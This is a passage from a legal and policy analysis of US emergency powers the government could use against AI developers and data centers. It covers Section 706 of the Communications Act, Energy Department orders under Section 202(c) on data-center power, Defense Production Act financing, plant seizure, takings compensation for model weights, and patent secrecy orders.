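More basically, these orders apply only to a "carrier subject to this chapter." The act defines a carrier as a common carrier for hire in interstate or foreign communication, meaning a company that carries messages for the public. A cloud provider rents out computing, and a frontier developer sells access to a model. Both services fit much better under the act's definition of an "information service," which covers generating, storing and processing information over telecommunications. The president could not use subsection (a) to make a cloud company run the Pentagon's jobs first, though he could do so with a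 rated order under the DPA.

Until recently, it was less clear whether internet providers were common carriers. In 2024 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service, which would have made its providers common carriers. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit set that decision aside in January 2025, holding that broadband is an information service. Under the act, a company is a common carrier only to the extent that it provides telecommunications services. A telephone company therefore remains a carrier for calls and for some of the private lines it leases to businesses, but not for ordinary internet access.

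The ruling removes much of the traffic that Conaty's scenario depends on. The government could cite the looser definition of a carrier in the eCFR, which covers a regulated company providing telecommunications facilities or services to the public for hire, but a regulation cannot enlarge the statute. Subsection (d) does not mention carriers, so the ruling does not limit it.

Conaty's concern about the word "war" is stronger, because the act does not define it and a president could try to apply it to an undeclared conflict or a campaign of cyberattacks. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications*, an account of his research, says the power is available in war or national emergency, but subsection (a) mentions only war. A federal regulation reprinted in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 47. Telecommunication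 § 47.213.0 Authority* confirms that the president may use the power only while the United States is engaged in a war.

Courts have rarely questioned a president's wartime control of communications. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a claim that Wilson had abused his discretion was "beyond the reach of judicial power." Conaty reads the case as letting the president define war. That reading seems too broad, since Congress had declared war in 1917 and nobody disputed that one existed. The decision better supports deferring to the president on what a war requires. The 2026 war with Iran could have tested the definition, but President Donald Trump does not appear to have issued any order under Section 706.

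### Whether Congress can still end the control of wires

When Congress added the power over wires, it provided in subsection (d) that it could end the president's control early by a concurrent resolution, which both houses must pass. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce stressed in 1941 that the resolution would not need the president's approval, so he could not veto it.

The Supreme Court put this check in doubt in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). A statute had let either house of Congress overturn the executive branch's decisions to allow certain immigrants to stay in the country. The Court held that when Congress changes people's legal rights or duties, both houses must pass the measure and present it to the president for signature or veto. A concurrent resolution passes both houses but does not go to the president. Weeks later the Court affirmed, without a full opinion, a ruling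 against a legislative veto that required votes in both houses.

Courts would probably reject the defense that the clause merely sets an end date for a temporary power, on terms the president accepted when he signed the 1942 law. The Supreme Court said in *Chadha* that a president's approval of a bill does not protect an unconstitutional provision in it from the courts. Because of that ruling, Congress rewrote the termination clause of the National Emergencies Act in 1985, but it did not change section 706.

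If a court struck down the clause that lets Congress end the president's Section 706 power on its own, the owner of a closed data center could argue that the whole power should be struck down too, because Congress would not have granted the power without the clause. But the Communications Act says that if one provision is invalid, the rest stands, so the president would probably keep the power and Congress would lose this check on it.

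Congress could still pass an ordinary law to end the control, but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Otherwise the owner would have to wait until six months after the war or threat ended. A war may end with a treaty or ceasefire, but the end of a threat is harder to identify, and the president would probably be the one to announce it.

### The bill to make shutdown orders expire

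In October 2020 Representatives Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, introduced a bill to restrict all four powers in subsections (a) to (d). The *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act of 2020* (U.S. Congress, 2020) would allow the president to act only against an "imminent and specific threat" to human life or national security. The president's order would have to be narrowly tailored and use the least restrictive means available.

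The President would have to notify the four party leaders in Congress and a list of senior officials before acting or within 12 hours afterward. The notice would name every person or company he had ordered to act, and he would have to publish it, except for details that were classified or could endanger lives. Without notice, an order would expire after 12 hours. With notice, it would expire 48 hours after the third of the four leaders received the notice, unless Congress enacted a joint resolution approving the order.

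Approval would take three-fifths of the members of each house (261 representatives and 60 senators if every seat is filled). It would also need a quarter of the members of the second-largest party in each house. If Congress did not approve the order, the president could not issue a similar one based on the same circumstances.

This design avoids the problem in *Chadha*, because the order expires by itself unless Congress passes a law to extend it. It would also make it very difficult for a president with a narrow majority to keep a data center closed for long. The high threshold could be a weakness in a real attack, because a minority in one chamber could end an order that most members thought necessary. Two days is also a short time to judge classified evidence about a cyberattack.

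The bill would also have protected companies that obeyed lawful orders and restored service promptly. According to *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, from Rep. Eshoo's office, it would have compensated both providers and their customers for losses. An AI developer that rented chips in a closed data center could therefore have claimed its own losses, a right it lacks under the current Section 706. But the bill did not define "war" or "facility," so courts would have had to settle the dispute over accelerators.

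Conaty's proposals would address the first of those gaps. He suggests tying the meaning of "war" in subsection (a) to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on sending troops into hostilities. He would also ban interference with free speech and let companies that receive an order seek fast review in the D.C. Circuit.

The House sent the Eshoo and Griffith bill to two committees the day they introduced it, and it went no further, according to LegiScan's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act of 2020* (2020). In September 2020, Senators Rand Paul, Ron Wyden and Gary Peters had proposed the simpler remedy of repealing the shutdown and takeover powers altogether. LegiScan's *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020* (2020) lists their bill as pending in the Senate Commerce Committee, where it died when that Congress ended.

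## The national energy emergency and power for data centers

No president appears to have used Section 706 to close a data center, but the Energy Department has issued emergency orders about data centers' electricity. In January 2026 it let grid operators in Texas, the mid-Atlantic and the Carolinas tell data centers to run their backup generators. By the summer it was letting the mid-Atlantic operator cut some data centers off from the grid for short periods. The department used Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which does not require a declared national emergency.

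President Donald Trump had declared a national energy emergency a year earlier. The declaration matters more for financing, because it helps the government fund power plants and transmission lines under Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) without the usual approval from Congress.

### The January 2025 declaration

Trump signed Executive Order 14156, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. In it, he found the country's capacity to produce energy and generate electricity "far too inadequate" for its needs. He called the shortfall an unusual and extraordinary threat to the economy, national security and foreign policy, and blamed it on the previous administration, some state governments and hostile foreign actors.

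The order does not mention AI or data centers. Trump came closest when he warned that the situation would soon get worse because of demand for energy "to power the next generation of technology." That April, in Executive Order 14262 on the electric grid, he named AI data centers as one cause of a surge in demand. The Energy Department has since quoted that passage to justify emergency orders.

Trump's declaration activated only one dormant power, a military construction authority. Otherwise, he told agencies to look for emergency powers they already had, and to send him recommendations if they needed the DPA or the power to take land. He defined energy to include oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, flowing water and critical minerals, but not wind or sunlight. In January 2026 he extended the emergency for another year by a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

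### What section 202(c) allows

Congress enacted section 202(c) in 1935, with wartime power shortages in mind. The secretary of energy may use it in wartime, or when he determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or of the plants, power lines or fuel needed to supply it, or "other causes." He may then require whatever generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity he thinks will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest. National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* notes that he can act on his own initiative, without notice or a hearing.

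Power plants usually run under pollution permits, so an order to run one longer or harder often conflicts with environmental law. An order that creates such a conflict may last no more than 90 days, but the secretary can renew it as often as he considers necessary. He must keep it consistent with environmental rules as far as practicable. A company that has to break those rules to comply with the order is not liable, even if a court later sets the order aside.

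Energy Secretary Chris Wright read that protection broadly in a February 2026 clarification, the Department of Energy's *Order Granting Rehearing* (2026). He agreed with a power company that the hours a generator runs and the fuel it burns under his orders would not count toward its yearly limits.

The protection covers only environmental law, so cloud customers could still bring claims against a data center's owner if its generators failed during an ordered switch to backup power.

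The companies that carry out an order can agree on who pays. If they cannot, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity sales, sets the terms, including compensation. Electricity customers normally pay in the end.

Until recently the department seldom used this power. According to the National Law Review, it issued 21 orders between 1977 and 2024, all for short crises such as hurricanes and extreme heat, and 61 in the next two years.

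### The winter storm orders on backup generators

Large data centers keep diesel generators or batteries so that they can survive a power cut. On January 22, 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Wright wrote to grid operators offering to let them call on this equipment. Three of them applied within days:

- **The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT)**, which runs most of the Texas grid, received an order lasting from January 24 to 27, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).
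- **PJM Interconnection**, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., received one on January 26. The Department of Energy extended it to February 2.
- **Duke Energy**, the main utility in the Carolinas, also received one on January 26. It was to expire on January 30, but the department extended it.

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-07* let Duke require generators at data centers and other large sites to run, but only as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 Energy Emergency Alert, the stage at which operators cut off ordinary customers. The order exempted hospitals, 911 call centers, water plants, military sites and similar facilities. Duke had a day to send the department a list of every generator it used. The order bound the generators' owners as well as Duke.

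These generators mostly supply their own sites rather than the grid, as Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026) explains, so running them frees up the grid power those sites would otherwise use. If a grid operator were 500 megawatts short, five data centers drawing 100 megawatts each could close the gap by switching to their generators.

Neither ERCOT nor PJM asked data centers to start their generators during the storm or immediately after it, according to Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power*. Duke does not appear to have done so in the Carolinas either. Some backup equipment did run in Florida, where the Department of Energy issued more orders during a later cold spell. The department's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026) reports that about 300 megawatts of backup generation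 helped steady the Florida grid on February 2. It mentions hundreds of Publix grocery stores but no data centers.

Wright said that the country had 35 gigawatts of idle backup generation. Analysts at Capstone, a research firm, found only about 9 gigawatts in federal data, some of it already enrolled in programs that pay customers to use less power. They told Utility Dive that grid operators had no way to make the generators run, and called the orders "a political tactic." PJM said it was still working out who had generators and how quickly they could start. It was also looking for data centers that would switch to their generators voluntarily, though the department's orders allowed it to require them to switch.

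The orders also caused air pollution. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that opposed a later request from PJM, pointed out that most of these generators burn diesel and that an emergency order lifts the usual limits on how many hours they can run. A few days of this may be tolerable in a national emergency, but people living near a large cluster of data centers would have reason to object if it happened several times a year.

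### From running generators to cutting the supply

In May, with a heat wave coming, PJM (2026) asked the department to let local utilities enforce the switch by disconnecting data centers from the grid, which would make them transfer automatically to their own generators. The department issued an order the next day, and E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* reported that it had granted the request. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in much of PJM's territory, describes a summer order as authority to curtail supply to data centers and other large users with backup generation. PJM received further orders on backup generation for June 30 to July 3, July 14 to 21 and October 13 to 16. It is not clear whether PJM disconnected any data center under these orders.

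Section 202(c) has therefore already served as the basis for cutting a data center's grid supply, so long as the site can power itself. A cut that left the site without power would be harder to defend, because the statute lets the secretary require generation, delivery, interchange and transmission but does not mention stopping any of them. The government could answer that during a shortage, an order to deliver electricity to homes and hospitals necessarily takes it from other customers. Grid operators already cut customers off in the last stage of an emergency, so a court would probably accept an order to cut off data centers first for a few hours.

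FERC has been less willing to single out data centers in ordinary times. On October 9, 2026, it rejected a PJM plan that would have let new large users connect without matching power supplies if they agreed to have their power cut ahead of grid emergencies. FERC thought the plan would intrude on states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large users, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. A data center's owner could raise both objections against an emergency order, although federal authority is stronger in a real emergency.

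The same day, FERC approved a registry of sites that demand 50 megawatts or more, with the location, power supply and expected growth of each. PJM wants the registry for planning, but could also use it to answer the question it could not answer in January. Officials preparing any later order on data centers would already have a list of these sites.

If officials wanted to cut a data center's power because they considered a model dangerous, Section 202(c) would be a poor basis for the order. The "other causes" in the statute are causes of an electricity emergency, and a training run on a well-supplied grid does not create one. The government would have a much stronger argument if the model were attacking the grid itself. Officials could also wait for a heat wave to use as a pretext, but the order would have to end when the heat did. Developers regularly save their progress during training,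 so a cut of a few days would delay a run without ending it, and a site with its own gas turbines might not be affected.

### The ruling on repeated renewals

The main court challenge to section 202(c) concerns a coal plant. Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, had planned for years to close its J.H. Campbell plant in May 2025 and replace it with other sources. State regulators and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the regional grid, approved the plan. A week before the closing date, the Energy Department ordered MISO and the utility to keep the plant available for 90 days. The department then renewed the order each time it was about to expire. If each order lasted 90 days, the plant would have been on its sixth by September 2026.

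The statute does not limit the number of renewals, so the challengers had more success disputing that an emergency existed. Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups made that argument before the D.C. Circuit in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The department argued that the threat of power cuts and the growing needs of data centers amounted to an emergency. On September 11, 2026, a three-judge panel disagreed and vacated the order.

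Judge Cornelia Pillard described section 202(c) as "a narrow, last-resort backstop." She wrote that the department's reading of "emergency" would invite frequent federal interventions and threaten the stability of the energy market (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). The department's reading also fit poorly with its own regulation, which defines an emergency as an unexpected shortage. When the department adopted that regulation in 1981, it said that section 202(c) was no substitute for prudent planning by utilities, according to the law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026).

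Benesch counts more than 40 orders and extensions since May 2025 that delayed plant closures and could now face similar challenges. Courts had paused several lawsuits over other plants until this ruling. The decision did not require Campbell to close immediately, and the government could still seek a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court. The decision also left a dispute over the $259 million it had cost to keep the plant open, which Consumers Energy wants to recover from customers in Michigan and 10 other states, according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*.

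The ruling is less of an obstacle to the data center orders than it appears, because a five-day order during an ice storm is close to what the court thought Congress had in mind. Wright's reasons are more open to challenge than the orders themselves. In the Duke order, he declared that an emergency existed "this winter across the continental United States," partly because demand had been growing faster than supply. The court rejected that kind of finding, but Wright did not need it because the storm was enough to justify the order.

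The short orders are also hard to challenge in court. Michigan waited more than 15 months for its ruling, while an order on backup generators expires within days. A data center owner who thought such an order unlawful would have to persuade a court to hear the case after the order had ended, by arguing that the department was likely to issue another.

### Financing power plants under Title III

Section 202(c) mostly redistributes electricity from existing equipment. The administration has turned to Title III of the DPA to get new power plants and lines built. Title III lets the government financially support companies that agree to expand production needed for national defense. The government can guarantee private loans (section 301), make loans itself (section 302), or buy goods, commit to buying them and subsidize production (section 303), but companies can decline the support.

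Before using section 303, the president must personally determine three things:

1. The resource, material or technology is essential to the national defense.
2. American industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without the government's help.
3. Purchases or other support under section 303 are the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way of meeting the need.

The president must notify the responsible congressional committees in writing before loans or loan guarantees add up to more than $50 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 303 requires the government to notify the committees of the shortage it wants to correct, and to obtain an act of Congress to spend more than $50 million on that shortage. The president can waive these requirements during a declared national emergency, or when he finds that the support is necessary to avert a shortfall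 that would severely impair the national defense. H.R. 7688, the House bill to revise the act, would change several of these rules.

On April 20, 2026, Trump signed five determinations under section 303 for the energy industry. He cited Executive Order 14156 and waived the section's requirements, including the notices and the $50 million limit. Akin's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* concludes that the Energy Department can now offer support more quickly.

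In each of the three determinations most relevant to data centers, Trump relied on both grounds for a waiver. If Congress ended the energy emergency, as some senators have tried to do, he could argue that the waivers remained valid because of his finding of a shortfall.

None of the three determinations names data centers as something the government may finance. The closest is the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-08* (2026), on coal and other round-the-clock power plants, in which Trump wrote that the country needs steady electricity for defense sites, industry and technologies such as AI. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) covers "large-scale energy and energy-related infrastructure," including site preparation, permitting and "enabling infrastructure." That would easily include a gas plant built to supply a data center, but the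 data center itself would be harder to include because it uses energy rather than providing it. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026) covers transformers, transmission lines and substations, which new data centers need and often wait years to get.

### Who may act and where the money went

Until September 2026 the energy secretary held the DPA powers over all forms of energy. Trump then let the interior secretary use them independently for the kinds of energy his department oversees. According to FingerLakes1.com's *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), disputes between the two go first to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body, and also to the National Security Council if they affect military operations or defense infrastructure. The change also covers powers under section 101 of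 Title I, which the interior, commerce and energy secretaries may each use on their own. A company that builds power plants for data centers may therefore receive orders and offers of money from more than one department.

The money for these projects comes mainly from $1 billion that Congress provided in its July 2025 budget law, available until September 30, 2027. Congress gave no further instructions on how to spend it. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traced the announcements up to late October:

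| Project | Amount announced |
|---|---:|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | Up to $425 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | Up to $75 million |
| Transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia | Up to $50 million |
| Constitution Pipeline, carrying gas from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |
| Oil refinery expansion in Tyler, Texas | Not announced |

The stated amounts total $592 million, including $500 million for coal. The funding for the power plants alone far exceeds the $50 million limit, so the waiver was important. None of the money went to a data center. The coal plants and the transmission lines, which should add about 290 megawatts of capacity, may help data centers along with other customers on the grid, but an export terminal does not relieve a domestic electricity shortage.

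Roll Call also found that officials had announced several of the projects alongside Republican candidates in contested races, weeks before the midterm elections. The administration had long favored these fuels, so the announcements do not prove that politics decided the choices. Still, under the notice and approval rules, the administration would have had to explain its choices to Congress first.

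The two tools work on different timescales and put different pressure on companies.

| | Section 202(c) | DPA Title III |
|---|---|---|
| What the government does | Orders companies to supply, deliver or stop drawing electricity | Pays companies to build or expand |
| Can a company decline? | No | Yes |
| Role of the declared energy emergency | None in law | One ground for waiving notice and approval rules |
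| How soon it has an effect | Within hours | Over several years |
| How long it lasts | Days or weeks, or 90 days at a time | As long as the project and the money last |

Foley's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* notes that the April determinations do not directly require companies to do anything, unlike the Title I order on the Sable pipeline in California.

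### Whether a lasting shortage is an emergency

The administration defends its orders by citing the harm from power failures in extreme cold. A winter storm in February 2021 cut off power to more than 4.5 million people in Texas, and over 200 people died. About a million people lost power during Winter Storm Fern in 2026, which the Department of Energy considers the more severe storm. The department attributes the smaller number of outages partly to coal plants it had kept open, including Campbell, which produced more than 650 megawatts on every day of the cold spell. It also issued its storm orders in just under five hours on average, faster than ordinary rulemaking could.

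The speed is a real advantage. The comparison between the storms is weaker evidence, because they hit different places and Texas has since required its power plants to prepare for cold weather. Campbell ran every day, which shows that it was useful but not that there would have been blackouts without it.

Critics answer that a foreseeable shortage is a planning problem. Utilities learn of a large data center years before it reaches full power, and state regulators are responsible for deciding what to build to supply it. Ted Kelly of the Environmental Defense Fund, which joined the Campbell lawsuit, told Grist that a president may declare an energy emergency as often as he likes, but that what he can do about it depends on the facts and the law. Gavin McCabe of the Natural Resources Defense Council doubted that the administration believed there was a shortage. By August, the administration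 had committed about $4 billion to pay companies to abandon offshore wind projects that could have supplied more than 15 million homes.

The critics are right about the coal plants, and the D.C. Circuit agreed with them. Their case against the storm orders is weaker, since a grid operator that is minutes from cutting off homes has no time to plan. But a lasting shortage also makes such emergencies more frequent. PJM received orders covering backup generators for five periods between January and October 2026. Each was short and responded to a real strain on the grid, so the ruling would probably not have stopped any of them. A developer that expects to lose grid power several times a year has a good reason to build its own power plant, which would also largely protect its data center from an order to cut the supply.

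## Other dormant powers that a declared emergency switches on

President Donald Trump used his January 2025 energy emergency to activate one military construction power, but he could have invoked many others. The Brennan Center counts 137 statutory powers that may become available when a president declares a national emergency, and 13 more that require a declaration by Congress. Few of them relate closely to computing. The list excludes the president's power to seize the plant of a company that refuses a military order, because he can use it without declaring an emergency.

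### The Brennan Center's inventory

The inventory took two years to compile. The Brennan Center's researchers catalogued every power that a declaration makes available, then looked for occasions when presidents had used each one. The Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018), in its September 2019 revision, sorted the 136 powers then on the list by how hard they are to activate:

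- 96 need only the president's signature on a declaration.
- 12 add a formality, such as a certificate from an agency head, whom the president can presumably instruct to sign it.
- 15 have a more substantial restriction, such as a link to a particular subject or to the use of the armed forces.
- 13 need a declaration by Congress.

About two-thirds of these powers appeared never to have been used, while presidents had used six of them more than ten times each. The true share of unused powers is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers searched Westlaw, a commercial legal database, for documents citing each statute, and Westlaw misses some routine uses. For example, it does not appear to include the thousands of secrecy orders on patent applications.

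The inventory leaves out laws for specific crises that do not use the word "emergency," such as the Insurrection Act, and powers from presidential directives or agency regulations. It also leaves out powers that need no declaration, such as rated orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA). It is therefore a good guide to what a declaration adds, but not to everything the government could do to an AI company.

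A declaration activates only the powers on the list. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, gives the example of Washington, D.C., where a law let Trump control the city's police for 30 days. He said he would declare a national emergency to keep control for longer, but none of the 137 powers covers the city's police. Goitein, who runs the Brennan Center's national security program, is a severe critic of Trump's emergencies, but her point follows directly from the statutes.

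The powers on the list that matter most to AI companies are the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), part of Section 706 of the Communications Act, and the waivers for DPA financing. Most of the others that could affect AI concern government contracts, military personnel and the protection of defense work.

### Ordering goods and seizing the plant

The main seizure power is section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the military draft law. The act was among the laws whose conditions President Harry Truman had not met when he seized the steel mills. Section 18 requires no war or declared emergency, only that the president determine that national security calls for prompt delivery of certain goods. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, still requires him to consult a board that the government abolished in 1953.

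Congress must have authorized the purchase of the goods "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" or for the Atomic Energy Commission, whose nuclear weapons work now belongs to the Energy Department. The company must operate a plant, mine or other facility that already makes the goods or could readily be converted to make them.

An order then works as follows:

1. An agency places the order and tells the company that it is using section 18.
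2. The company must give the order whatever precedence the president sets, over private and government orders alike, and fill it on time.
3. If the company "refuses or fails" to do so, or does not supply the right kind, quality or quantity, the president may take immediate possession of any of its facilities.
4. A government agency runs the facility to make what the government needs, and pays the owner rent.

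If the company and the agency disagree on price, the company must deliver the goods and settle the price afterward. The president may seize a plant even when the company has tried to comply and failed, but only a willful failure to give the order precedence or fill it on time is a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

For any order above $25 million, the government must notify the armed services committees and wait through 60 days of a congressional session. This delay would apply to any order of more than 833 accelerators, at an assumed $30,000 each. The Pentagon can place a rated order under the DPA without this delay, which is a good reason to use the DPA first.

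During the 60 days, either house of Congress may block the order by passing a resolution of disapproval. That veto is almost certainly invalid under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which ruled against such vetoes. A court would probably keep the notice and delay requirements, which are useful without the veto. The government could argue that Congress would not have wanted those requirements without the veto. If a court agreed, the government could place orders of any size immediately.

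Section 18 covers "articles or materials," so it clearly applies to chips and servers. It does not mention services, which makes it a poor fit for rented cloud capacity or online access to a model. A copy of a model that the Pentagon runs on its own computers looks more like an article, though a developer would dispute that a file of numbers is an article.

If Anthropic had refused a section 18 order for Claude, the government might also have found little to seize. The president may take only the company's own facilities, and a developer that rents its chips could argue that the data center belongs to someone else. The section keeps laws on employees' health, safety and employment standards in force in a seized plant, but it does not require anyone to work there, so officials could not make the engineers stay. A chip factory or a cloud company's own data center would be a more useful target.

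### The wartime version and its history

Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, contains a similar power, formerly numbered section 2538. It applies only in wartime or when war is imminent, but Congress does not have to declare war. The president may order military supplies through the defense secretary and seize the plant of a company that refuses. The owner receives fair compensation for the goods or a fair rent for the plant. This power has no $25 million threshold and no waiting period.

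This power descends from a 1916 law that the War Department used in September 1918 to take over the gun maker Smith & Wesson after the company rejected a federal labor board's decision. Labor disputes also led to most of the seizures during the Second World War. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, soldiers took over a North American Aviation aircraft plant in California where workers were on strike. In 1944, soldiers carried the chairman of Montgomery Ward, a large retailer, out of his Chicago office.

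The Montgomery Ward case is the closest to a dispute over a data center. The company argued that the wartime seizure law did not cover it because it sold goods and did not produce them. A federal appeals court disagreed and read "production" to include distribution. The government returned the business before the Supreme Court could decide the case. A court that accepted such a broad reading might well decide that a data center produces the models trained in it.

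EBSCO's *Wartime seizure power and the Supreme Court*, an encyclopedia entry, concludes that the Supreme Court generally upheld wartime seizures of businesses, except that of the steel mills. No president appears to have seized a plant under section 18. In January 1991, during a lapse in the DPA, President George H. W. Bush issued an order delegating the power to place orders under section 18.

### What the owner of a seized plant or model could claim

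The owner of a seized plant can seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause as well as under these statutes. The owner can ask a court to stop a seizure they think is unlawful, or accept that it is lawful and sue for more money in the Court of Federal Claims.

The usual measure of compensation is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For a data center the government takes for a year, that would be a year's market rent. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had occupied a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the owner had no other plant from which to serve its customers. The Supreme Court held that, in addition to rent, the government owed compensation for any transferable value the customer base had lost during that time. A cloud company whose customers moved to a rival during a seizure could make the same claim.

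Other precedents favor the government. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Court held that the government, which had requisitioned a tugboat in 1942, did not have to pay the part of the tug's price that its own wartime demand had created. If Pentagon purchases had driven up the price of accelerators, a company whose accelerators were requisitioned might therefore receive less than the market price.

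Model weights would be much harder to value. A developer could show that they are property, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets. But developers rarely sell the weights of their best models outright, so a court would have few comparable sales. The government can also take a copy and leave the developer with the original.

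Suppose a model cost $500 million to train, should earn another $2 billion in profit before newer models replace it, and could be licensed to the military for $150 million a year. These numbers are invented. The developer's loss depends on what the government does:

- If it uses a secure copy for one year, the developer can keep selling the model and has lost about $150 million in license fees.
- If it also bars the developer from using the model, the loss could approach $2 billion.
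- If the government's copy leaks, the developer could lose much of the $2 billion, but the government would argue that a leak is an accident, not a taking.

The $500 million training cost is the easiest figure to prove, but it matches none of these losses. The $2 billion is a forecast, and the government's experts would say that a better model could have made this one worthless within months. A developer might win its case and still wait years for the money, and the model would be obsolete by then.

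### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The government can also keep an invention secret. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* requires the commissioner of patents to impose a secrecy order when the government has a property interest in an invention and an agency head believes that publishing the patent application might harm national security. If the government has no property interest, the commissioner shows sensitive applications to the defense agencies and imposes an order only if one of them asks for it. The applicant then receives no patent and may not disclose the invention without permission. Willful disclosure is a crime.

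A secrecy order doesn't require a declared emergency, but a declaration can make the order last much longer. A peacetime order expires after a year unless the agency determines that the national interest still requires it. Under the U.S. Code, an order issued or in effect during a national emergency declared by the president "shall remain in effect" until six months after the emergency ends. In wartime, an order lasts until a year after hostilities end. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979, so a secrecy order tied to it could already have lasted for decades without a yearly review.

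It is unclear whether the extension still works this way. An inventor could argue that the extension is an emergency power, which the National Emergencies Act (NEA) requires the president to name, so an emergency over Iran does not prolong an order unless he cites the patent law. The government could answer that the extension is automatic, so nobody exercises a power when it occurs. The Brennan Center found 5,792 orders in effect at the end of the 2018 fiscal year, 85 of them new, but could not determine how many of the rest depended on an emergency rather than yearly renewals.

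An inventor may claim compensation for the damage and for the government's use of the invention. The amounts can be small. The Federation of American Scientists, which tracks invention secrecy, records a December 2015 settlement that paid the inventors a lump sum of $63,000.

A secrecy order could stop the inventors of a new chip design or training method from publishing it in a research paper, but only if the invention is in a patent application. Frontier developers usually protect model weights and many training techniques as trade secrets instead of filing for patents, so secrecy orders can't cover them. Chipmakers are more exposed because they file far more patents.

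### Emergency contracts, reservists and criminal law

A 1958 contracting law lets defense-related agencies sign contracts, change them or pay in advance without following the usual rules on government contracts, within certain limits. They can do this only during a declared emergency and for six months afterward. Agencies have used the law continuously since 1958, partly because the NEA exempts the law from its procedures, including the requirement that a president name the statute when declaring an emergency.

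Agencies have also used this law to promise to cover contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work. A developer asked to supply a model for a weapons system could request such a promise, which the DPA does not automatically provide. Because the company has to agree to the contract, the government can use the law to persuade AI companies to do risky work but not to force them.

The military personnel powers are more coercive, but they apply to few people. During an emergency declared by the president, the military may call up to one million members of the Ready Reserve at a time to active duty without their consent, for up to 24 months. It may also recall certain retired officers. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's then chief product officer. Calling up reservists like them could take senior people away from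 AI companies at short notice.

A president may also temporarily appoint any qualified person as an officer, up to the rank of major general. The government used this power in 2004 to put four civilians on a panel that reviewed military commissions. It could appoint an AI researcher to run a military program, but the researcher could decline. None of these powers lets the president conscript civilian engineers. Congress would first have to restore the draft, which it let lapse in 1973.

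An emergency also extends parts of criminal law. One statute sets a prison term of up to 30 years for willfully making defective war material while knowing or having reason to believe that it will obstruct national defense. The government used it against some manufacturers during and after the Second World War. The statute would fit a hidden flaw in a military model much better than a refusal that the developer had trained into the model and disclosed to the Pentagon.

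The table summarizes the powers most relevant to AI, apart from those in IEEPA, Section 706 and the DPA.

| Power | What must happen first | What the government may do | Remedy for the owner or worker | Past use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 18 orders and seizure | Neither war nor a declaration | Order military goods and seize the plant of a company that fails to supply them | Fair price or rent | Orders delegated in 1991; no known seizure |
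| Title 10 orders and seizure | War, or imminent war | Much the same, for military supplies | Fair price or rent | Smith & Wesson in 1918, under an earlier version |
| Patent secrecy | Neither, but war or an emergency can prolong an order | Withhold a patent and forbid disclosure | Compensation for damage and use | 5,792 orders in effect in 2018 |
| Emergency contracting | Declared emergency | Sign, change or prepay contracts outside the usual rules | The company can decline | Continuous since 1958 |
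| Ready Reserve call-up | Emergency declared by the president | Call up reservists for up to 24 months | Military pay and a right to return to the civilian job | 1991 and 2001 |
| Temporary officer appointments | War or a declared emergency | Appoint qualified civilians as officers | The person can decline | Four civilians in 2004 |
| Espionage Act designations | War or a national emergency | Make a site that prepares military goods a "prohibited place" | Challenge in court | No known prosecution |
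| Defective war material | War or a declared emergency | Prosecute the maker | Defense at trial | Some Second World War manufacturers |
| Suspension of nuclear licenses | War or an emergency declared by Congress | Suspend the license of a reactor, including one that powers a data center | Compensation if the government operates the plant | No known use |

### Why the emergency need not match the power

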